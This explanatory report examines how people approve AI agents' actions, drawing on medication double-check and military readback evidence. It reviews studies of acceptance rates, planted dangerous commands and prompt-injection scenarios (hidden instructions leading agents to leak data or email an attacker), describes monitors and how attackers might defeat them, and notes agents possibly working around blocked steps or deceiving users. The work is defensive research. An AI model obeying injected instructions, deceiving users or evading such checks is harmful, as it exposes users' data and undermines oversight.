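These figures suggest that writing better procedures after each event was not enough to make such events rarer. They don't measure how often verification fails. Conduct of operations also covers communication, labelling, record-keeping and much else, so many of the events may have had nothing to do with a second check. The review also didn't count the checks that staff did correctly.

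The evidence from close air support is similarly indirect. In June 2014, a US air strike in Afghanistan killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier. According to FEDweek's *Poor Communication, Execution Led to 'Friendly Fire' Incident*, the official investigation found that the team had failed to carry out the fundamentals of the mission. The investigators judged that the team could have avoided the deaths by understanding its equipment, following standard procedures and communicating well. Rasmussen (2007), a US Navy commander, had argued in a master's thesis that the armed services had become no less likely to hit friendly forces or civilians by mistake since the 1991 Gulf War.

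These investigations have the same bias as hospital ones, because a readback that catches a wrong digit usually leaves nothing to investigate. To measure what the readback adds, researchers would have to record the location at each step, from the controller's first measurement to the weapon system, and count the errors the readback caught and missed. They could do this safely in training exercises, where the organisers know the targets' locations.

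## How people approve AI agents' actions

Military procedures specify which details a second person must check. An approval prompt for an AI agent usually shows the next step and lets the approver decide what, if anything, to check. Since 2025, several studies have measured how often people accept these steps and how many bad ones they catch.

### What an acceptance rate can show

The most detailed figures on everyday approvals come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In manual mode, its coding tool, Claude Code, asks the user before Claude runs a command on their computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve them without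 reading.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check commands. Suppose five of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user rejects those five and 25 harmless ones that they would rather do differently, while a careless user rejects 30 harmless commands and accepts all five dangerous ones. Both accept 97% of the commands. Similarly, a nurse's signature doesn't show how carefully the nurse checked a medication.

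Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user can reject a sound plan because they want a different design.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let Claude run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, Blockchain News reported, but these experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

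Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer reviewing each action and instead stepping in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted in The Greek Courier, 2026) acknowledges that some of the change may be people adjusting the settings to their taste, since the tool asks for approval by default. People who distrust the tool are also less likely to reach 750 sessions. These figures don't measure whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

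*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

### One dangerous command among many

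Anthropic planted errors to test whether people caught them, as researchers did in the simulation trials with nurses. A research company ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

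Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The overall rate is far lower than in the 2026 trial, where nurses checking alone found about two-thirds of planted errors. But the nurses met an error in roughly every second dose, while the testers had seen only ordinary commands before the dangerous one.

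Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI model reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had rejected only six. The testers would have rejected about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. The two checks were separate, so neither could have influenced the other. Some commands probably looked harmless to both, just as a confusing label can mislead two nurses who check it separately. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught by about half a percentage point.

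Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers from August 2026, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk. People might read more carefully when they have something to lose, though the accident reports suggest that many don't. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The software blogger Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't make people safer, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

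Data from real use provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are unusual, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

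### Judging a plan before the agent acts

An approver may not be able to tell what a single command is for, but can compare the steps of a plan with the goal. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this. In the study, 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant, which ran on the now-outdated model GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones.

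One group of participants could edit the plan, a second could correct each action as the assistant proposed it, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. The table gives the range across the four groups and how often the assistant succeeded when nobody could intervene.

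| Task | Original plan | People who judged the plan correctly | Success with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% |

On average, people judged half of the plans correctly, the same score they would have got by trusting every plan. Most people trusted most plans, whether or not the plans were flawed.

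The scoring makes people look worse than they were, though. The credit card task usually came out right despite its flawed plan, so people who trusted the plan made a reasonable prediction. The trip's plan was correct, but the assistant then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so people scored as correct for trusting that plan were usually wrong about the outcome.

The currency task is the clearest test. Its plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it never completed the task unless someone edited the plan. Although a tutorial had explained the format, only 11% and 20% of people in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan distrusted it.

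Being able to intervene helped with some tasks and hurt others. Editing raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But some people edited the alarm plan, which had been correct, and its success rate fell from about 92% to about 79%. Correcting individual actions helped most with the trip task, raising its success rate from about 5% to about 22%. Across all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, with no reliable difference. People who took part in planning were less confident in the plan than those who didn't, and people who reviewed actions were less confident in the execution.

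Participants who edited a plan had already read the assistant's version, so the study tested how people confirm and correct a plan. Its results can't show what would have happened if people had sketched their own steps first.

### Checking finished work

Reviewing what an agent has already done can make people more confident without helping them detect its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

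In the first, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them then found the right answer.

In the second study, people judged an agent's answers using one of three summaries of its work. They identified 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one said they would have followed a similar process. But someone can make a mistake while following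 a sensible method, as happened in the Edmonton overdose.

For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the agent's record. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the original, which was not a meaningful difference. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came entirely from people rejecting two fewer correct answers.

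The new display made people about 40 seconds faster, on average, when they found an error. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the original display. This may be because the new display put a green tick beside each requirement that was met according to the agent's record, even if the agent hadn't met it. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

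In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only the basics. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

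In 65 of the 71 cases, they checked the code beyond what was required. In 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of those 40 cases, but in five of the 35 they failed to recognise what the evidence meant.

One task asked for a program that keeps a running total of a customer's charges. The agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge followed by an equal refund would, as long as the reviewer knows the total should then be zero. The reviewer reconstructs the answer for only this one case, which takes far less work than writing the whole program again.

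Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. Anthropic's experienced users may therefore know when to interrupt an agent because they are good programmers, but it is also possible that they don't know when to interrupt.

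People also seemed to check more carefully just after a failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come between the failure and the defect. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but the pattern fits the inspection experiments, in which people searched less carefully after a partner who seemed reliable.

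### Actions that nobody asked for

An agent can also competently do something the user never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

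People who were asked about each of the 18 actions blocked about 60% of the seven that went too far and allowed 94% of those the tasks required. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. This group blocked 54% of the seven. Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful, although 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

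A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of the seven excessive actions that they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked about every action individually. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the assignment was not fully random. The result is still a warning about "deciding first", because these people had mostly put off deciding what the assistant should do until it asked them.

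Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people who approved actions individually, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. They approved about a third of the requests to take the other six actions. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

None of Yan's extra actions came from an attacker. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether approvers catch the effects of prompt injection. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so an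 approver can notice the problem only if they know the user's restriction and what the file contains.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of them malicious. There were four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people using each.

| What the approver saw | Malicious proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
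| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came with the extra information. Approvers who saw the user's restriction and the earlier steps could compare the proposal with them. The log also came from a recorder that the attacker couldn't alter, not from the agent's own account. Rearranging the information may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was a reduction of about 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious proposals with either version.

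Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the malicious proposals, though they had good reason to be suspicious because half of all the proposals were malicious. Real attacks are much rarer, so Anthropic's test, in which people saw a single dangerous command among routine ones, probably better shows what happens to attention in practice. But Hossain's volunteers were protecting an invented user's data and hadn't written the instructions themselves. People who know exactly what they asked for might notice more.

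The study used scripted proposals and measured whether people rejected them, not whether they realised that someone had tampered with the agent's inputs. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. They also describe *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which compared people working alone with people overseeing an agent on deceptively designed websites. Overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and increased their mental workload.

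### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

None of these studies asked approvers to write down the action they expected before seeing the agent's proposal. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI advises and a person decides.

Researchers call methods that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing". The person may have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or wait before the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Because the researchers tested several methods together, the result isn't evidence that committing first works on its own. People tended to find the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

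In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help, to test whether it mattered if they recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. An approver who commits to an answer through reconstruction may likewise resist good proposals as well as bad ones.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Violence is hard to predict, and people with little basis for their first answer may have little reason to defend it against the AI's. A checker who calculates a dose, by contrast, has a definite figure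 to defend.

Giving people part of the work to do doesn't necessarily help either. *AI Watchdog* describes another experiment in which people who saw a partial AI solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution did better still. In five further experiments, with 731 people in all, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. People seem much more likely to check when checking is easy, so an approver who has to reconstruct a complicated action from scratch may well give up and accept the agent's version.

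A pause is less demanding. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who reported high trust in the AI had to wait 10 seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. They relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. They already knew the AI's answer, so the benefit came from extra time to consider it, not from judging independently.

Some people already do part of their thinking before an agent acts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who set limits and worked out plans with the agent beforehand, then monitored it and reviewed the results. Planning together gives the developer a clearer idea of what should happen. But because the agent helps form that idea, the developer may come to expect a mistake that was in the plan. Nurses who talk each other through a dose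 can pick up each other's mistakes in the same way.

### Time pressure and military approvers

None of these approval studies tested military personnel or gave approvers only seconds to decide. The closest thing to a deadline was a timer that turned red after five minutes in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they checked less when rushed. The interviews didn't measure how many more errors they let through as a result.

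The decision times that Hossain and colleagues recorded suggest that a short deadline could make approvers' checks less effective. With a short description, half the decisions took 16 seconds or less, and people approved most of the malicious proposals. Decisions with the more helpful screens took about twice as long. An approver with 15 seconds would probably not finish reading the log, let alone work out the right action independently. This would need testing, because trained staff who know the task may be much faster than volunteers, and some of the comparison could happen before the proposal arrives.

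## Should approvers reconstruct an agent's action before seeing it?

The studies of AI agents didn't test reconstruction, so medication checks offer some of the best evidence on whether it would help. The argument for reconstruction has five steps:

1. An approver who sees only a proposal has nothing to compare it with and can only judge whether it seems sensible.
2. Seeing the proposal first makes the approver more likely to agree with it.
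3. An approver who works from a separate source will seldom make the agent's mistake.
4. Comparing the two versions will expose any difference.
5. Approvers will do the work properly.

None of the medication studies involved an AI agent, so applying their results to approvers is extrapolation. Nurses who double-check a colleague's work are looking for honest mistakes, whereas an attacker can choose the change most likely to get past an approver.

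### How well the medication evidence supports each step

A plausibility review, as Pfeiffer and colleagues call it, is unreliable but can still help. The Toronto nurses caught none of the unsuitable orders, while nurses in the UK simulation caught most of the problems. An approver can do better than a plausibility review if, before the agent started, someone recorded what it was meant to do.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a record of the user's wishes helps monitoring software. Their monitor traces where the data in each file came from and compares a proposed action with the limits the user set. It detected 69 of 80 violations that had built up over several steps. Without the user's limits, it had to judge an action by how risky it looked, as an approver with no such record would. It then detected only 30 of the violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

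The evidence that seeing the answer first does harm is weaker than hospital policies suggest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. But the 2026 nurse trial had no group that heard the answer first, and the Toronto researchers found no benefit when they rearranged a checklist to reduce checkers' expectations. The effect probably exists, but nobody has measured its size for medicines.

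Redoing work from the source catches random slips very well. Students who typed their data twice left far fewer errors than those who checked by eye. The method fails when both people use the same wrong source, as the staff did with the child's blood thinner. Reconstruction may work better against prompt injection than against many hospital errors, because a tampered message can only mislead an approver who relies on it, while a confusing label misleads every nurse who reads it.

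The comparison can also go wrong, as it did in the interferon case. Software should compare the two numbers, because a person checking by eye can be misled by what they expect to see.

The last step is the weakest, because ward nurses seldom checked independently even where policy required it. A policy alone probably won't make approvers who accept nearly every prompt do better. Unlike a ward, an approval system can hide the proposal until the approver has entered something, but it can't make the approver take that entry from the right source.

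### A resupply flight

In this invented example, a battalion orders 300 kg of water for B Company at grid 4215 7730, to arrive at 06:00. An AI agent plans the flight using messages, weather reports and stock lists. An attacker has altered one message to say that B Company has moved to grid 4815 7730. Each grid unit is 10 metres, so the false location is 6 km east of the real one. The agent proposes a flight with the right recipient, load and time but the wrong destination.

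An approver who looks at this proposal has little reason to object. The location is in the right area, and the agent can explain that it used the latest reported position. An approver who asks for evidence will see the altered message.

To reconstruct the action, the approver opens the battalion's original order, which the agent can't edit, and types in four values before the proposal appears. Software then compares those values with the exact command that would go to the aircraft.

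| Field | Approver's entry | Agent's command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | B Company | B Company | Match |
| Place | 4215 7730 | 4815 7730 | Mismatch |
| Load | 300 kg water | 300 kg water | Match |
| Time | 06:00 | 06:00 | Match |

The mismatch stops the flight, and the approver doesn't have to notice one changed digit or suspect an attack. The comparison would also catch an accidental error, such as the agent copying the grid reference wrongly.

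The software can't determine which location is right, because B Company may have moved. The approver has to ask the battalion over a separate channel, since a reply to the altered message might reach the attacker. If the company has moved, the battalion amends the order and the approver enters the new location.

Whether the method works depends on what the attacker can reach.

| What the attacker changes | What happens |
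|---|---|
| A message that only the agent uses | The values differ and the flight stops |
| The original order, before anyone reads it | Both use the false location and the flight goes ahead |
| The approver's display of the order, as well as the agent's message | The approver types the false location and the flight goes ahead |
| The command, after the comparison | The flight goes ahead unless the software checks again |
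| The route, which the approver didn't enter | The flight goes ahead on the attacker's route |

Reconstructing the action doesn't help when the order is false, for the same reason that a readback couldn't have corrected the wrong coordinates near Sayd Alim Kalay. A program tested in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) had the same problem. It compares an agent's steps with the user's request. When a different person took over the account partway through, the program did no better than chance at detecting the change, because the newcomer's requests now defined what the agent was supposed to do.

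A corrupted display can show the approver a false order or report a match when the values differ. The comparison software and its screen must therefore run where neither the agent nor anything it reads can alter them. For the most dangerous actions, the approver could read the order on a separate device or on paper.

If the altered message had led the agent to cancel the flight, the approver would have had no proposal to check. If the approver enters the four values as soon as the order arrives, the software can catch this case too, by raising an alarm when an order has no matching flight.

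### What the method needs

The separate source has to be independent of the agent. If the agent can edit the folder that holds the order, or if the approver works from the agent's summary of the order, the approver's version and the agent's version may contain the same false value.

The approver also must not see the proposal until the entries are complete, which rules out previews, notifications that mention the location and forms that the agent has already filled in. The software should then lock the entries. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, whenever people who used double entry left an error, they had made the two sets of entries match, sometimes by introducing a new mistake. An approver who sees a mismatch might similarly "correct" 4215 to 4815. To prevent this, a second person could settle mismatches by checking the order.

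Approvers should have to enter only a few fields, the ones where a wrong value would do serious harm. Organisations can easily choose the wrong fields. ISMP gives the example of a hospital where a prescriber, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all work out or confirm a cancer patient's body surface area, but nobody verifies that the chemotherapy is for the right cycle and day. Checking the cycle would add more than asking a nurse to calculate the area again.

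Every extra field also adds a chance of a false alarm, because approvers make mistakes. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* found between 70 and 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields when people extracted information from medical records. If errors in different fields are unrelated, an approver who enters four fields will get at least one wrong in about 2.8% of actions at the lower rate (1 − 0.993⁴) and 73% at the higher rate. The lower rate seems a better guess, because a short order with labelled fields should be much easier to read than a medical record. Most of these errors would delay a correct action but not let a bad one through, because an approver is unlikely to enter exactly the attacker's value by mistake.

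Finally, the software must compare the entries with the command itself, not with the agent's summary, which is indirect evidence like the pharmacist's syringe of air. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. An attacker might also change the command after approval. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details the person reviewed, and check again if those details change.

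Even the exact command may not tell an approver enough, as some of the accidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* showed. Software can't compare a command like "run deliver.py" with the location and load an approver has worked out. Reconstruction works only if commands state the recipient, place, load and time separately, and the equipment does only what those fields specify.

### Proposals to record intent first

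Several research groups have proposed recording what the user wants before an agent acts, but most leave the work to software. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 systems that apply an individual user's permissions to an agent. In six, users write their permissions in ordinary language. Another five predict the permissions from the user's request or other context without asking. Twelve enforce the permissions through fixed code or by asking the user, so enforcement doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement. No system fully combined low effort for users, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

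Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to interrupt the user often or to rely on an AI reviewer that gave the user little insight or control.

*PlanGuard* (2026) comes close to an independent double check by machine. A separate planner is given only the user's instruction and the list of available tools, and it lists the actions the task should need. When the agent tries to act, software compares the action with the planner's list and blocks any tool that isn't on it. If a value differs, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless, such as "last_week" versus "lastweek".

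That final judge also reads the agent's reasoning. An agent that has read a hidden instruction may give a persuasive reason for following it, so the judge is like a nurse who hears a colleague's explanation before checking. The planner avoids this problem because it never sees the agent's reasoning or the material the agent has read.

*AgentVisor* (2026) includes a check on the values in each action. If the user asked the agent to write to one person and the agent addresses the message to another, the check is meant to block the message, even though sending one was part of the task. The resupply flight needs the same kind of check, because the agent was supposed to send a flight and only the location was wrong.

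Shavit's program makes such a comparison automatically. Before the agent reads anything, a language model lists the tools the task should need and any values that the request determines. Ordinary code then checks each step against this list. In one task, a user asked for the names and email addresses of the people invited to a networking event. The event's description contained a hidden instruction to send an email to an attacker. The code blocked the email because the task needed only calendar and contact lookups.

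When Shavit replayed recorded runs of an older agent, the full set of checks cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3% but also flagged 40% of legitimate tasks. The list of permitted tools alone cut the attack success rate to 10.2% and flagged 16% of legitimate tasks.

These results probably overstate the protection, since a live agent might find a way around a blocked step. Newer agents may also need it less. When Shavit ran a newer agent without any defence, it followed the hidden instructions in none of 20 attempts. Twenty attempts are too few to show the newer agent is safe, and the attack wasn't designed for it.

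AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, involves the user more directly and treats the agent as a potential attacker. Before the agent shops alone, the user approves limits on what it may buy, on a screen that no language model may operate. The agent then chooses a purchase, and ordinary code checks that the purchase is within the limits.

This satisfies two of the conditions, since the screen is separate from the agent and the code examines the real purchase. But the shopping agent drafts the limits that the user approves. A user who reads "up to $500 from any seller" and clicks "accept" is still confirming a proposal, only earlier. For this to count as a reconstruction, the user would have to enter the amount and the permitted sellers before seeing the draft.

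*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting a task. This could catch a misunderstanding early, but it has a similar weakness. If the agent states the goal and the developer agrees, the developer has heard the agent's answer before forming their own. The agent could instead ask the developer to name the files it may change.

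According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon Web Services already lets developers build agents that return control to a person, who can change the details of an action or add information before it runs. An organisation could use this feature to have approvers reconstruct an action if it hid the details the agent proposed until the approver had entered their own.

### Several right answers, or a better-informed agent

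Reconstruction works best when there is one right value, and many tasks don't have one. Two good programmers will fix the same fault with different code, so a difference between the approver's version and the agent's would be little evidence of an error. In Shavit's plans, 61% of the steps had no restrictions on their values. Checking the order of steps lowered the share of successful attacks from 5.5% to 3.3%, but raised the share of legitimate tasks that the program blocked from 16% to 31%.

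*SIEVE* (2025) describes a system that also builds a plan from the user's instruction but doesn't force the agent to follow it rigidly, because the right tools and values can change as the agent learns more. An approver can allow for this by entering only what the order specifies, and by giving a range where several values would do. For the resupply flight, the approver might enter one exact location and an arrival time between 05:30 and 06:30. Reconstruction is of little use if nothing about the action has a definite right value.

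The agent may also be right when the approver's source is out of date. If B Company has moved and the agent has the new location before the approver's source does, the reconstruction stops a correct flight. Like the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's reading, the approver may resist a correct value. Asking the battalion settles the question but takes time.

How much this matters depends on how often orders change. If one order in five changes after the approver has read it, the check will stop a fifth of correct flights, and approvers will learn to treat a mismatch as a sign that the agent has newer information. They would then approve an attacker's false location too. A unit whose orders change this often should first make sure that changes reach the official order quickly.

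### Copying and reduced effort

Approvers may find a way to copy the proposal even if the software hides it. They could ask the agent what is in the order, or ask a colleague who has already seen the command. The nurses in Sutherland's study shared their answers because that was the quickest way to get two signatures, and a busy approver has the same incentive.

An organisation can test for copying by planting wrong values in some proposals and blocking the resulting commands. If an approver's value matches a planted one, the approver copied it instead of working from the order. Approvers may also work more carefully if they expect individual feedback on these tests, as people did in Cymek's monitoring experiments.

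Such feedback might also help counter reduced effort. An approver who thinks the agent is usually right, and that software will catch any difference, may read the order less attentively. Similarly, people inspecting circuit boards missed more defects when a robot had inspected the boards first.

Reconstruction gives the approver some protection against this, because the software has no expected value until the approver enters one. Approving a finished proposal takes one click, but to enter a location the approver must at least look at the order. It is unknown whether that is enough to keep people attentive after hundreds of correct flights. Adding a second approver could make things worse if each relied on the other, so it would be better to make one person clearly responsible for the entries.

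### Letting a machine match the order

If the battalion's order already exists as data, a computer can compare it directly with the agent's command. Having an approver retype the order takes time, introduces typing errors, and may have no benefit. Hospitals have moved toward automated checks with barcode scanning. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists said scanning saved time because it could replace a colleague's manual check.

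*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four reviews, which suggest that scanning barcodes on wards may reduce errors in the drug, dose, patient or route but does little to prevent timing errors. The results varied widely between studies, perhaps because hospitals introduced and used the scanners differently.

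People also work around machines. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and found that technologies built into nurses' work were the most effective group of measures against medication errors. In one of the studies, researchers watched nurses in four Dutch hospitals give 5,793 medicines using barcode scanners. The nurses departed from the intended procedure in 62.7% of cases.

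The closest hospital parallel to matching an agent's command with an order is an infusion pump that receives its settings from the patient's electronic record. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, write that US hospitals have implemented this technology poorly. In a before-and-after study that Eze and colleagues include, three hospitals connected their pumps this way, and errors fell by about 16%, from 114.6 to 96.5 per 100 infusions. The connection removes the step at which a nurse can type the wrong rate, but other kinds of error remain.

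Machine matching has had larger effects on AI agents in tests. Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models as agents, with and without their monitor blocking suspicious actions. Blocking reduced the number of attacks in which the agents carried out unauthorised actions from 52 and 58 out of 120 to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The monitor found 69 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 51 when the record of earlier steps was incomplete.

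When a trustworthy order exists as data, software should compare it with the agent's command, and nobody should have to retype the order. Reconstruction by a person is still useful when the order arrives by voice, on paper or in loosely worded text, or when an attacker may have altered the digital copy but not the original.

People also have to judge whether the order itself makes sense, since a scanner will accept a dose that matches a mistaken order. Approvers could use the time they save on matching to judge whether the agent's instructions make sense, preferably before the agent starts work and at a different time from any comparison.

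### The time it takes

In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. If an approver took as long to reconstruct an action, reconstructing 1,000 actions would take about 107 hours, and reconstructing a tenth of them would take about 11.

This extrapolation is rough because the nurses were mostly doing primed checks, and a check could include inspecting a syringe as well as reading a chart. An approver who types four values from a short order might need less than a minute, while one who has to search several documents could need much longer. The figure also leaves out time spent investigating mismatches.

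Reading every proposal more closely also takes time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 38.6 seconds when approvers saw the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. If the average were about the same, reading 1,000 proposals this way would take about 11 hours, as long as reconstructing 100 actions at the Sydney rate. Approvers in that study still accepted a third of the malicious proposals. Reconstructing 100 actions would be a better use of the time if those 100 included most of the dangerous ones, but not if an attacker could place malicious actions among the other 900.

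The time needed to catch one bad action depends on how common bad actions are. If each reconstruction takes t minutes, a share p of actions is bad and reconstruction catches a share d of those, then each catch takes an average of t / (p × d) minutes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad and reconstruction catches 80% of them. At 6.4 minutes per action, each catch takes about 133 hours. If the actions are riskier and one in 100 is bad, it takes about 13 hours. That could be worthwhile if it prevents a fatal mistake, but it is hard to justify for an action that someone can undo.

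### Choosing actions when time is short

An approver who takes 6.4 minutes to reconstruct each action can get through about nine an hour. If agents propose 20 an hour, the queue grows by about 11 every hour, and the approver will soon start to hurry. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, with each extra request moving reviewers closer to approving without reading. It also notes earlier research on attacks that flood reviewers with requests. An adversary who can't redirect a resupply flight might settle for causing enough mismatches to delay it.

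The actions most worth reconstructing are hard to reverse, could cause serious harm and have a few values that someone can look up in a source the agent can't alter. Sending supplies to a location and paying a new account fit this description, but reading a weather report doesn't. In Shavit's replays, letting the agent look up the user's own data without a check didn't increase the number of attacks that did harm, because the program still checked any later step that sent or changed something. Opening an outside web page needed a check because private data can leak through the page's address.

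*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends saving checkpoints for reversible actions, so that developers don't have to catch every problem beforehand. A military unit can restore a deleted file, but it can't retrieve supplies that have reached the enemy.

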